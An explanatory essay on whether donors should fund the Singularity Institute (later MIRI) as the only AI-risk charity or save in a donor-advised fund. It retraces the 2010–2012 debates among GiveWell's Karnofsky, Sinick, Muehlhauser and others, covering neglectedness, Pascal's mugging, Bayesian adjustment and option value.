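# Should donors fund the only charity working on AI risk, or wait for a better one?

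## The question and the dispute it came from

Donors who choose a neglected problem often find that few organisations work on it, and sometimes only one. If that organisation looks weak, they must decide whether to fund it or wait for a better one. People worried about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argued over this choice at length between 2010 and 2012. They disagreed about whether to fund the Singularity Institute (SI), a small American charity that was then one of very few groups working on those dangers. It appears as SIAI in older texts and has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. The question arose again in 2025 and 2026, when the owners of large new fortunes pledged them to charity.

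A donor with $10,000 thinks the danger from advanced AI matters more than any other problem. She has read what the only charity in the field publishes, but its arguments seem loose to her and its staff have little to show for their years of work. She can give the charity the money anyway. She can save it for the same problem, in the hope that a better charity appears or the existing one improves. Or she can give to a different cause, such as health care in poor countries, where good charities already exist.

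The usual argument for giving anyway is that this problem matters most and only one organisation works on it, so donors should fund that organisation. This is the only-organisation argument, or the only-game-in-town argument. The incumbent is the organisation already working on the problem, and the entrant is a better one that may appear later. A thoroughly reformed incumbent also counts as an entrant, because it would serve the donor just as well as a new organisation.

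An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Donors who prioritize such risks usually do so because they give weight to future people. Extinction would kill everyone alive at the time and prevent everyone who would have come later from existing. On that view, even a small reduction in the risk can outweigh a great deal of ordinary charity, so these donors have little interest in switching to another cause.

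Marginal impact is the good that the next dollar does, and it can differ widely from the average good per dollar. A charity may do excellent work with its first $500,000 and have no good use for another $10,000, while a mediocre one may need only one more hire to do something valuable. The donor in the example needs to know the marginal impact, but nobody has a reliable way to measure it for a small research charity.

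A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor hands over the money now and cannot take it back, but may wait for years before recommending which charities should receive grants from it. The sponsor legally controls the money and need not follow the recommendation, though sponsors usually do. Donors can therefore set money aside until another charity starts working on AI risk, without being able to spend it on themselves as they could from a savings account.

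### What SI was for

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised SI's reasoning in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 May. As Karnofsky understood it, SI's staff saw some chance that within 20 to 100 years someone would build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. They thought it would probably act to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world, and that humans could not stop it. Because the things humans value are a tiny subset of the things a machine could pursue, the AGI would remake the world in a way that left no room for people unless its designers took great care. SI wanted to work out a theory of "Friendliness", a way to give an AGI goals reasonably in harmony with what humans want, before anyone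 built one.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford, also studied risks from AI. In 2012 SI's executive director named SI and FHI as the two organisations working most directly on the problem. FHI was an academic department that produced papers and books, while SI ran conferences, recruited supporters online and hoped one day to assemble a team to build a Friendly AI. SI was the only option for donors who wanted to fund such a team, but those who wanted more generally to reduce the danger from AI had at least two options.

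### Sinick's proposal to save, August 2010

GiveWell started in 2007 and looked for charities that could demonstrate their results. In 2010 it worked on areas such as international aid. Some of its readers also followed SI and kept asking GiveWell what it thought of SI. In *Singularity Summit*, a short GiveWell blog post from June 2010, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, that he did not consider SI a strong opportunity for a donor, and that he meant to learn more.

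A reader then asked him whether, for anyone who values total utility, even the best charity for people alive today could compete with one that achieved a small reduction in existential risk. Karnofsky agreed with the statement "if taken literally", but he saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that existential-risk charities are the best ones to support. None of the ideas he had heard for reducing the risk directly had convinced him that it would do any appreciable good. This matters for the donor with $10,000, who may be right about the importance of the problem and still know nothing about what her money would do at SI.

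Jonah Sinick, who wrote on LessWrong as multifoliaterose, agreed with SI that reducing existential risk was ultimately more important than aid to the developing world, and he wanted a credible charity to give to. That August he published a series of posts criticising SI. He ended the series on 21 August by proposing that donors save their money in a donor-advised fund until a transparent and accountable existential-risk organisation existed.

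Sinick's reasoning started from incentives. He drew on the LessWrong user Roko, who had pointed out in the essay *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* that markets pay people for being useful to others and that charity has nothing comparable. He also drew on a 2009 guest post by Dario Amodei, who would later run the AI company Anthropic, about his own giving. Amodei advised expecting complex undertakings to go wrong by default, especially in charity, where recipients can't directly tell donors whether the help works. Sinick concluded that donors should assume the worst about a charity that is not open and accountable, and he did not think SI met that standard. He thought its staff had yet to make a compelling case that AI was the most cost-effective place to reduce existential risk, and that they had poor connections to professional science. He therefore judged that saving had the higher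 expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability).

An early version of the post also recommended two of GiveWell's favourite health charities, VillageReach and StopTB, to donors who put existential risk first. One commenter objected that if another dollar to SI made catastrophe more likely, such a donor would do better to burn the cash, and the health charities were irrelevant to the argument. If another dollar made catastrophe less likely, the health charities could compete only through some slight, indirect effect on the same risk. The commenter suggested more fitting alternatives: FHI, a donor-advised fund for existential risk, money for GiveWell to study existential risk charities, or gifts to SI on condition that it met transparency milestones. Sinick rightly accepted the point and removed the two charities. When donors have decided that one problem outranks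 the rest, giving to another cause is hard to defend unless they believe nothing useful can be done about the first. From then on, the argument was mostly about whether to give the money or hold it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, SI's best-known researcher, replied that assuming the worst was not a rational way to bet, and that Sinick had never stated how much accountability would be enough. Sinick then set a test, promising SI $2,000 in a year if GiveWell had by then awarded it two stars for donors interested in existential risk. SI's representative was keen on the rating but said that GiveWell did not know how to evaluate this kind of work objectively, and that SI did not either, at least not directly. Donors who wait for proof may therefore be waiting for something that no charity in the field can supply, but if they give without it, they may never find out that the money did nothing.

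About a month later, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, Sinick wrote that he had raised his concerns sincerely but that the series had failed as communication. In February 2014 he added a note to the top of its first post, *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), saying he had worked from "a somewhat unrepresentative picture" of SI. He still thought his concerns were legitimate, though less weighty than they had seemed, and he wrote that SI had changed so much since 2010 that his criticisms no longer applied to MIRI. He added the same judgment of MIRI to the top of the post that proposed saving. He revised his view of one charity but not his general claim that donors should save their money when the existing charity is poor. If he was right about the changes, a donor who followed his advice in 2010 would have had somewhere to send the money by early 2014.

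### "Hold" or "sell", February 2011

SI's supporters went on giving, and for some of them, whether to give or hold on to their money was a practical decision involving significant sums. During the charity's December 2010 matching drive, the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, one donor reported giving $2,700, the entire current balance of a bank account, and promised to find more before the drive ended. Another reader wondered how someone who did that would cope with an emergency.

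Two months later GiveWell interviewed Jasen Murray and others from SI, and Karnofsky wrote up the conversation. SI was spending about $500,000 a year. He noted four full-time salaries, ranging from $36,000 to $80,000, and a programme for visiting fellows that cost about $15,000 a month. Over the previous year SI had raised between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. The staff were writing papers on decision theory and Friendliness, courting academics, and planning a panel of experts to sort out confused literatures on subjects such as nutrition. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays into two books on rationality.

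Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more activity. SI's representatives answered that they had no immediate plans for more funding. They liked to keep a slight surplus for conferences and for promising people they might want to hire. They were also thinking about better premises, and the panel of experts needed money, though it might end up outside SI. They said a real project to build a Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year, but only once the groundwork and the right team were in place.

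Those answers help show how much difference an extra donation would have made. SI's income already matched or exceeded its costs, so an extra $10,000 in early 2011 would probably have sat in its account for some time. Whether the donor gave or waited, the money would have been held for the cause, and the practical difference was who would later decide how to spend it.

Karnofsky concluded that SI was not asking GiveWell to send it new donors, so he asked SI's representatives about its existing ones. Borrowing terms from stockbroking, he asked whether SI was a "hold", meaning that current donors should keep giving but nobody else should start, or a "sell", meaning that nobody should give. The interview ended without an answer.

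Karnofsky and SI's representatives discussed what might settle the dispute. Karnofsky accepted many of SI's more controversial premises, including the danger itself, but was far from convinced that SI had the right team or approach. He wanted to see achievements that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, commercially viable inventions, or publications outside philosophy. SI's representatives were already pushing to publish in academic journals, but they were warier of patents and products, because knowledge that helps anyone build AGI could work against their mission. Karnofsky was sceptical of this objection because he thought a team with real insight could prove itself on something benign, such as speech recognition or translation. This makes waiting for evidence harder, because a charity with this mission has a reason, good or bad, to keep some of its best evidence to itself.

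By January 2012, Karnofsky had reported in a comment under his old blog post that SI's people had implied they could use more money after all, but had shown no interest in explaining how. GiveWell still did not consider SI a strong opportunity for donors.

### Karnofsky's recommendation, May 2012

By then GiveWell had opened GiveWell Labs, a branch that would consider any charity in any sector, so it could no longer exclude SI as out of scope. Karnofsky published his reasons for not recommending SI.

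Karnofsky doubted both SI's approach and the organisation itself. Even if SI built an AGI that it believed to be Friendly, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the formal argument for it, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He thought a "tool" AI, which works out options and displays them as Google Maps displays routes, would be much safer than an "agent" that carries out its own plans, and he complained that SI's writers neglected the distinction. He also put the chance above 90% that the contrast between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless or unimportant. He criticised the organisation for vague arguments, few impressive endorsements, no demanding test of its own abilities, low output per person, and a belief in its staff's superior rationality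 that no achievement supported. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from SI, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. He thought SI's new leaders were interested in transparency, and he expected some improvement.

Near the end he turned to donors who were still determined to give within the cause. He rejected the argument that a donor who cares about "Cause X" should support "Organization Y" because it is the only one working on that cause. He had already written that he would be extremely wary of funding a group with such apparent weaknesses, even if he fully accepted its mission and saw nobody else pursuing a comparable one. He advised these donors to give to a donor-advised fund and announce that the money would later go to organisations that reduce existential risk. One person could set up such a fund for several donors and put "existential risk" in its name.

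This in effect answered the 2011 question with a qualified "sell". Karnofsky judged that, given SI's finances, withholding money was probably better for its mission than donating. But he found a stronger case for SI having some funding than for its having as much as it did.

Karnofsky expected that if SI's work affected the risk of extinction at all, it would raise that risk. A donor who believes this need not consider timing, because giving would be harmful this year and next. But Karnofsky thought it far more likely that the work would have no effect, and his advice does not depend on the claim of harm. He held that the effect on SI's incentives was reason enough to withhold money, at least for a donor who accepted his criticisms. For the donor in the example, who thinks the existing charity is merely weak, the choice depends instead on how much better a new one would be and how soon it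 would arrive, and Karnofsky estimated neither in his post.

Readers disagreed in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a separate thread on the competence charges. One commenter called the points familiar on LessWrong and thought everyone should already know not to donate. Another replied that he had often heard the opposite there and had found Karnofsky very persuasive. Karnofsky (2016) later recalled that most of the supporters he met relied mainly on a different argument, that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make SI the best charity. He dismissed this reasoning as "Pascal's Mugging," and SI's leading figures also disowned it.

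### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser had joined SI in September 2011 and was its executive director by the time Karnofsky published his post. He had read a draft and conceded before publication that the complaints were either correct, especially about SI's past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in SI's writing. He therefore spent little of his long public reply defending SI's past.

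Muehlhauser conceded that if somebody launched an organisation that was better at reducing AI risk and just as flexible, SI should probably fold and try to move its donors, supporters and best staff there. But he thought reforming SI would be easier. It had already attracted attention, money and talent, and its staff had learned from experience how to run an unusual kind of charity. The danger it worked on was further off than most people think ahead, and it sounded to outsiders like science fiction or apocalyptic religion. Very few researchers were available to recruit. A new organisation would have to spend a lot of time and money learning the same lessons. He granted that SI had also acquired some bad reputation, which a new organisation would escape, but he judged that reform was still the better choice overall.

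The argument is reasonable. If the most likely entrant is a reformed SI, the donor needs to know whether SI can reform without her money. SI's own people disagreed about that. Muehlhauser listed recent improvements, including a strategic plan, a donor database, and consolidated bank accounts that three or four people checked regularly. Yudkowsky added that these would have been impossible on earlier budgets. Muehlhauser doubted it, since many of the changes had cost very little. He wrote that he had solved most problems by reading expert advice and asking people who had solved them before, and that when he first phoned SI's advisers, most said nobody from SI had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky then explained that he meant the money had kept SI alive, and able to take a chance on paying Muehlhauser, well before anyone knew he would end up in charge, not that a lack of funds was to blame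 for SI's difficulties.

Muehlhauser also had a practical objection to the donor-advised fund. He asked which charity would administer it, and what would happen if that charity ignored the donor's wishes. Karnofsky replied that an account with Vanguard, Schwab or Fidelity was simple to open, and that he doubted any of them would overrule a recommendation to fund a group like SI. Muehlhauser looked into it and agreed. Donors could therefore hold their money, but it was still unclear whether there would ever be anything better to spend it on. Wei Dai, a regular on LessWrong, asked Karnofsky for the probability that a good enough organisation would appear within five or ten years if many of SI's donors held their money back. Muehlhauser wrote that he would also like to hear the answer.

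## Whether being the only organisation is a reason to fund it

Wei Dai asked about a better charity that might appear later. Some of SI's supporters thought the absence of any other charity was reason enough to give now. One of them argued on LessWrong that anyone who took the danger from AI seriously had even less reason to want to get rid of the only people trying to prevent it. A critic replied that people with the right aim can still be dangerously deluded. That is correct, although the critic did not believe SI's staff were deluded.

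The only-organisation argument, as people usually state it, has two premises:

1. Reducing the danger from advanced AI matters more than solving any other problem.
2. SI is the only organisation working on it.

The conclusion is that donors should fund SI. Neither premise concerns what SI would do with the money, so the conclusion doesn't follow without at least three more:

3. The next dollar given to SI does some good.
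4. It does more good than the same dollar held back and spent on the same problem later.
5. It does more good than it would at the best charity in another cause.

A donor who accepts premises 2 to 5, and wants her money to do as much good as possible, should give to SI. Premise 1 now matters only as support for premise 5, since slightly useful work on an enormous problem may beat excellent work on a small one. It can't support premise 3, because work on an important problem can make the problem worse. It doesn't support premise 4 either. If the danger turns out to be ten times as important as the donor thought, a dollar usefully spent on it does ten times as much good whether she spends it today or in five years.

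Karnofsky accepted much of the first premise in the interview that GiveWell (2011) published, but still did not recommend SI. He had complained in the comments on GiveWell's 2010 blog post that most arguments for focusing on existential risk would sound equally good whatever the facts about the particular proposals and people. The two-premise argument has this fault, because it would support funding SI just as strongly if SI's staff were twice as able or did no work.

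Donors don't need precise figures to judge the missing premises. After Sinick apologised for his 2010 posts, one reader complained that he had never estimated the effect of a donation even to the nearest order of magnitude. Another reader, rwallace, replied that nobody had the data to do so. rwallace thought donors needed to know whether the next dollar would do good or harm, and how large its effect would be relative to the same dollar spent elsewhere. Sinick agreed. Knowing whether the dollar would do good or harm settles premise 3, and knowing the relative size of its effect settles the other two. But in 2010, people who knew SI well disagreed even about whether it would do good or harm.

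### What neglect does support

A problem is neglected when it gets little money and attention for its size. Diminishing returns give donors good reason to look for such problems, since the first capable people to work on one can take the best opportunities and leave weaker ones for those who arrive later. Sinick accepted this in the 2010 debate. He thought that another dollar would do more at a highly accountable existential-risk charity than at a charity for the developing world, but that this might reverse if existential risk received a huge amount of money.

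This reasoning holds only if somebody can take the opportunities that a problem offers. If nobody has yet written the basic papers on a subject, the first good researcher to try may achieve a great deal for one salary. A charity that can't recruit that researcher, or doesn't recognise which papers need writing, will spend the same salary and miss the opportunity. In 2010 Sinick guessed that researchers on Friendly AI differ in productivity by many orders of magnitude, as he believed pure mathematicians do. He suspected that SI's researchers were not near the top, because such people are rare and very few people were thinking about the subject. A new charity would have trouble finding them for the same reason.

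Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Let one point be a fixed, very small reduction in existential risk. Suppose the next $10,000 would produce 100 points if given to a capable team working on AI risk, and 1 point, through indirect effects, if given to the best health charity. AI risk is therefore a hundred times as promising a cause as health care for this donor. But no capable team exists. The sole organisation has a 5% chance of doing as well as a capable team would, a 10% chance of doing 60 points of harm, and an 85% chance of making no difference. Its expected result is 5 points of good minus 6 points of harm, or −1.

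If the chance of harm is 5% instead of 10%, the expected result rises to +2, which is better than the health charity's but still only a fiftieth of what the cause could offer. No donor could tell a 5% chance of harm from a 10% chance by reading a small charity's papers and meeting its staff. The problem is equally important and neglected in either case, so a donor can't use those facts to work out which chance is right.

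Neglect may also be a bad sign, because a problem can lack organisations when able people have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. In 2012, Karnofsky made a related objection to Muehlhauser's case that AI was the most important existential risk. He wrote that Muehlhauser had discussed how much good it would do to deal with the risk well, but not how likely a donor was to be able to help.

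### How the only organisation can do harm

In August 2010, Paul Crowley argued in the comments at GiveWell that a donor need only believe that an existential-risk charity lowers the risk on average by more than a negligible amount, and need not be confident that it works. Sinick accepted the arithmetic, but thought that in practice donors had to take special care to check that an organisation was making a positive difference at all. Another reader had asked what would happen if a charity meant to reduce the risk ended up causing the disaster.

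In 2012, Karnofsky worried that SI could make the danger from AI worse by promoting its own approach to building an AGI. He thought this approach was more dangerous than ordinary software development, in which people test each version before they rely on it. His objection did not depend on the "tool" AI he preferred being safer, because later researchers might find another approach that was. One of SI's defenders replied that SI's choice of approach hardly mattered, because somebody would eventually build the most dangerous kind of AI anyway and the world needed a defence against it. Muehlhauser answered that the self-improving agent was only one approach under consideration, and that SI wanted to host the experts who could work out which was best.

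SI could steer AI development in a dangerous direction only if AI developers listened to it or if it built something powerful itself. A donor who thinks the staff are too weak to solve the problem should usually also doubt that they could cause a catastrophe by trying. In the example with points, she would have to lower both the 5% and the 10%.

A weak organisation can damage its cause's reputation. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, Sinick objected that some of Yudkowsky's public remarks put people off thinking about existential risk at all. He had raised this with Michael Vassar, SI's president, and understood him to think that anyone so easily put off was too irrational to have useful thoughts on the subject, though Sinick allowed that he might have misunderstood. Sinick did not find this view credible. A participant in the 2010 debate reported that most of the people they had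 met outside LessWrong who had heard of SI thought it was full of crazy people, and that some who thought so had science doctorates from leading universities.

This evidence comes from one person's acquaintances, and nobody measured how many able people SI drove away or attracted. But being the only organisation makes this kind of harm worse, because outsiders take its manner and judgment as typical of everybody who worries about the problem. They would be less likely to do so if the field had fifty charities. Sinick did not claim to know that the harm outweighed the good. In the same post he allowed that donations to SI reduced existential risk on average if Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at SI, was right.

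A charity that fails also uses up money and people that another organisation could have used. One participant in the 2010 debate made this argument about both SI and FHI, and feared that donors might systematically increase the risk by funding organisations that had not shown they were accountable. There were very few suitable researchers, so one wasted career could matter more in this field than in medicine. But a career is wasted in this sense only if the researcher would otherwise have done something more useful about the problem. While SI and FHI were almost the only employers, many of SI's recruits would probably have gone into unrelated work, and SI would keep them from more useful work on the problem only once a better employer was ready to hire them.

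### Shulman's three cases

Shulman, a commenter, persuaded Sinick to drop the two health charities from his recommendation. He distinguished three cases. If the next dollar to SI raised existential risk, the health charities were irrelevant, and if it clearly lowered the risk, SI was the better choice. In the third case, SI reduced the risk, but by less than the health charities did indirectly, for instance by keeping poor people alive or making effective charity more prestigious. Shulman thought this case very unlikely.

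The example with points shows why. The organisation produces 5 points of expected good, and its expected harm is 60 points multiplied by the chance of harm. Its net expected effect falls between 0 and the health charity's 1 point only if the chance of harm is between about 6.7% and 8.3%. Below that range, the organisation is a better choice than the health charity, and above it, nobody should fund the organisation. The range is narrow because the health charity's effect is so small compared with the good and harm the organisation might do.

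Yet Karnofsky's position in 2010 was close to this remaining case. He had said that no idea he had heard for directly reducing existential risk had a "non-negligible" positive effect. About a week after Shulman's comment, he explained at GiveWell that a non-negligible effect had, among other things, to exceed that of everyday good works, which add to the money and skills that humanity can draw on. The range between no effect and the effect of everyday good works is narrow when the possible good and the possible harm are both large. It is not narrow for somebody who thinks an organisation will almost certainly change nothing, because the organisation's expected effect is then close to zero and even a slight indirect benefit from everyday good works can exceed it.

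A donor in that position still doesn't have to give to the health charity. SI and the health charity both do very little about the problem she cares about most, so she loses very little by giving to neither for now. Shulman made the same point to Sinick, who had said he gave to GiveWell's charities partly to encourage others to be transparent. Shulman told him that he could send that signal by putting the money in a donor-advised fund and announcing his policy, and that giving it to a cause he thought less important was wasting it by his own standards.

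### Which charities SI had to beat

Karnofsky compared SI with every charity that asks the public for money. In his reply to the 2012 discussion, he wrote that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky seemed to think they only had to show that AI risk was overwhelmingly important and that SI compared well with other groups focused on it. He did not agree that reducing existential risk should outweigh everything else a donor cares about, so he saw no reason to compare SI only with the few other groups in its field.

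Muehlhauser (2012) wrote *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* as someone who thought that reducing existential risk was really important and that the Singularity Institute (SI) was an important target for "optimal philanthropy". He explained in the comments that for people who already put existential risk first, the question is which of the charities working on it to support. He said SI was exceptionally well suited to the task compared with the alternatives, though not compared with some ideal organisation. Yudkowsky said he would leave it to others to compare SI with charities unrelated to existential risk.

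Muehlhauser was right that a donor who has decided on good grounds that AI risk comes first should compare only the charities working on it, and needn't consider how good a charity for rare diseases is. But SI could be the best of two or three groups and still do no good, and then she should fund none of them. Muehlhauser seems to have accepted this, since he also wrote that he would leave SI if he came to believe it couldn't reduce existential risk with the money it received. Karnofsky's summary of Muehlhauser's position was therefore a little unfair.

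This donor can learn from other charities even if she would never fund them. Most organisations that attempt something very difficult fail, and she can use their record to judge how likely SI is to succeed. A commenter called TheOtherDave made a similar argument. He wanted extraordinary evidence that SI was better than any other charity at using money to reduce the risk of extinction, because he thought the claim was extraordinary. Yudkowsky replied that people often mistake claims with large consequences for improbable ones. Global warming has enormous consequences, but it follows from ordinary physics, so its consequences are no reason to demand special evidence for it. TheOtherDave answered that he called the claim about SI extraordinary because it is false of nearly every organisation, so without further evidence it is probably false of SI.

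Another commenter explained why that further evidence was hard to get. An overweight man of 60 might have a 10% chance of a heart attack within ten years. If a charity treats a large group of such men and only 5% have heart attacks, it is probably doing well, and if 12% do, it should try something else. Suppose instead that the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years is 1%, and that spending $5 million on brilliant mathematicians would cut it to 0.8%. The decade will most likely pass without a catastrophe, whether or not the mathematicians achieve anything. TheOtherDave's low starting estimate is therefore reasonable, but even an honest and capable charity would find it very difficult to overcome.

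Karnofsky added that the standard should depend on how an organisation describes its mission. A group that works only on a theory of safe goals for an AI can say what it will produce and when, and outsiders can look for others doing the same work and compare qualifications. A group that aims broadly to reduce the risks from AI, and for now mostly builds a community of supporters, gives donors much less to check, so they have to be far more confident in its people. The description also affects whether the group is the only one of its kind, since FHI shared SI's mission only under the broader description.

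People also disagreed about what the cause should include. *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014) began with a disagreement about terms. Karnofsky said that he was interested in global catastrophic risks and that this was the right focus. This wider category includes disasters humanity would survive. A donor who takes his view can choose among groups working on pandemics or nuclear war as well as AI, so the only-organisation argument hardly applies to her.

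### "Even a tiny chance"

Some donors thought they didn't need the missing premises. They reasoned that the future might contain so many people that even a tiny chance of saving it was worth more than anything another charity could do. Karnofsky heard this defence most often from SI's supporters and called it Pascal's Mugging.

Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Pascal's argument that a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. In his story, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic to kill unimaginably many people. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but can always name a number so large that, even multiplied by the tiny chance that the threat is real, it seems to justify paying. Most people are sure that the victim shouldn't pay, although it is hard to say exactly where the calculation goes wrong.

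Karnofsky did not object to small probabilities as such. In the 2010 comments at GiveWell, he told the philosopher Nick Beckstead that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figure. He used "mugging" to mean a case where he had no sense of the probability except that it was very low, but the stakes were so large that he seemed obliged to pay. He felt that SI was such a case. He couldn't comfortably put its chance of success above any threshold, and he gave it a chance at all only because his brain couldn't assign a low enough number to a vague hypothesis. He accepted that anyone confident that the chance was above 0.01% should reach a different conclusion.

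Beckstead had compared these donations with voting. In some swing states the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election is about 1 in 10 million, and nobody calls voting a Pascal's mugging. A 1-in-10-million chance of lowering existential risk by one percentage point lowers it, on average, by one part in a billion. Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could do that much. He also thought that people can often be sure a probability is above some low threshold even when they can't say what it is. These are good replies to anyone who rejects all small probabilities. But a reduction of one part in a billion would save, on average, about seven of the people alive in 2010, so the case still depends on the value of future generations. It also assumes that the donations are effective, and Karnofsky doubted that donations to SI were.

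SI's best-known researcher, Yudkowsky, also directly rejected the only-organisation argument. After SI became MIRI, he answered a critic who had cited a recorded talk in support of the charity as an example of Pascal's reasoning. He promised to renounce the talk if it put the chance of Friendly AI saving the world no higher than 1 in 2,000, because he wouldn't take on a long project himself at such odds. He wrote that there ought to be at least one effort with a better chance. If there wasn't, he thought people should start one, and those who couldn't should fund anybody launching a new project whose odds were not known to be so poor.

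The talk turned out to give a figure of about 7%, which Yudkowsky compared to the odds of an internet start-up succeeding. He added that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar raises the probability of success only slightly, and that this is harmless as long as the whole effort has a fair chance. But the 7% came from multiplying several guesses, including a 30% chance that, if humanity came through safely, current work would be the reason. Another reader objected that a donor would then need to believe there was a 30% chance that her choice of organisation decided the outcome. Yudkowsky thought it wrong-headed to combine a large chance that Friendly AI matters with a tiny chance that MIRI would be instrumental in it. But a donor can have ordinary reasons for believing both, such as a low opinion of MIRI's staff.

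### Kaas's reply

Karnofsky had made a more general case against high estimates in two posts in 2011, with mathematics by Amodei. He argued that a donor should treat an estimate of a charity's impact as a noisy measurement and combine it with her prior, which is her view of how much good charities generally do. He called this Bayesian adjustment. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, and the estimate is *x*, with an error whose standard deviation is *s*. The donor's best guess is then *x* / (1 + *s*²). If *x* is 10, the best guess is 5 when *s* is 1 and about 0.1 when *s* is 10.

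In the second post he assumed that errors grow in proportion to estimates. If the error is as large as the estimate, the best guess becomes *x* / (1 + *x*²). The best guess is then 0.5 for an estimate of 1, 0.3 for an estimate of 3, and about 0.1 for an estimate of 10. Past a certain point, the more a charity claims on shaky evidence, the less a donor should expect from it. Existential-risk charities make some of the largest claims and can offer little hard evidence for them.

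Steven Kaas wrote SI's reply, which was still unfinished when Karnofsky and Muehlhauser argued in 2012. He illustrated Karnofsky's point with an imaginary charity whose work might return 0, 1 or 100. The return of 100 is so improbable that the return of 1 contributes 50 times as much to the expected value. For example, the chances might be 50% for the 1 and 1 in 10,000 for the 100. An analyst then reports that the return is 100, and such a report is four times as likely if it is true. The ratio falls from 50:1 to 50:4, so the return of 1 still contributes far more.

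Kaas accepted this arithmetic but thought that Karnofsky had built the conclusion into his priors. On a bell curve like the one above, a true value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than a value of 0, so the donor has almost ruled it out before seeing any evidence. If that prior is right, she should almost never see an estimate of 10 with an error of only 1, so seeing one gives her good reason to doubt the prior. Kaas argued that nobody knows enough to justify such extreme confidence, and that it would have led people to false predictions in the past. He also warned that donors go too far if they mark down an estimate that an analyst has already marked down for looking too good to be true.

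Kaas was right that a donor shouldn't dismiss very high returns just because they are high. Karnofsky's advice to look for several independent lines of evidence still holds despite the criticism, since better evidence makes *s* smaller whatever the prior. Kaas concluded that *competent* efforts to reduce existential risk are still likely to be the best use of a donation. Karnofsky's complaints about SI's staff, methods and record were evidence about its competence, and they don't depend on the shape of a prior. A donor can agree with Kaas about the cause and still think that SI would waste her money. She can also think that SI would do some good with the money, but keep it because she expects a better use for it later.

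## How to calculate the value of waiting for a better charity

A donor who holds her money for a better charity is guessing how soon that charity will appear, how much better it will be, and how much less her money will do by then. Wei Dai asked Karnofsky only how soon. If Karnofsky had answered that there was a 50% chance of a good enough organisation within ten years, a donor couldn't have acted on that alone, since waiting ten years may be worthwhile for a charity fifty times as good but probably isn't for one that is slightly better.

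Mathematicians call this kind of choice an optimal-stopping problem. Someone has to decide when to stop waiting and act, while opportunities turn up and losses from delay build up. Economists have solved versions of it for landowners, firms and job seekers. Much of what they found applies to donors, with some important exceptions.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Suppose a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%. If the firm builds now, it can expect sales worth $2,200 in today's money, which is $600 more than the factory costs.

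If the firm waits a year, it can build only if the price rises. The factory will then be worth $1,700 more than it costs, and a 50% chance of that is worth about $773 in today's money. Building now is worth $600, so the lecture notes *Financial Engineering in Energy Markets*, which contain this example, value the chance to delay at $173.

The firm gains by waiting because it avoids building a factory that would lose money. If it had to decide next year without seeing the new price, waiting would be worth only about $545, less than building immediately. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

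*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) developed the idea for decisions about the natural environment. A landowner who builds on a wilderness can't turn it back into one. If she will know more next year about what the wilderness is worth, she has a reason to wait, even if building looks slightly better today. The book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) later gave the first detailed account of the same approach for firms. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that the two theories are formally equivalent and stressed that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting.

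Option value alone doesn't justify delay. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann 1985) corrects an economist who confused the option value of preserving land with the whole net benefit of preserving it. The option value is never negative, because an owner who learns more can always ignore what she has learned. The net benefit can be negative if the land would have earned a lot in the meantime. Similarly, being able to choose a charity later never hurts a donor, but she may lose more by waiting than she gains from having that choice.

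In its account of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD says that this kind of option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible decision and an opportunity to learn more. The donor with $10,000 is uncertain, and she can't get a gift back. If she waits, she will find out whether anybody has started another charity for AI risk, but she may not find out whether it is any good, because it would be as hard to evaluate objectively as SI was.

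### How a gift differs from a factory

The donor can split the money, giving $3,000 and holding $7,000, whereas a firm can't build a third of a factory. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when people can choose how much to develop, rather than only all or nothing.

If every dollar a donor gives does the same amount of good, there is no advantage in splitting the gift between now and later, because whatever is right for the first dollar is right for the last. That assumption is reasonable for a gift of $10,000 to a charity that spends $500,000 a year, but not for a gift of $5 million, because the charity would run out of good uses for the money long before it had spent it all. A donor giving that much may do best to give part of the money now and hold the rest.

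Donors can also learn by giving. The landowner can study her wilderness without building on it, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann call the landowner's case independent learning and the oil company's case dependent learning. People who can get the information only by acting have a stronger reason to take some action now. How much they should do depends on how much they can learn from a small start. The oil company may learn what it needs to know from a few exploratory wells, in which case it has no reason to develop the whole field at once.

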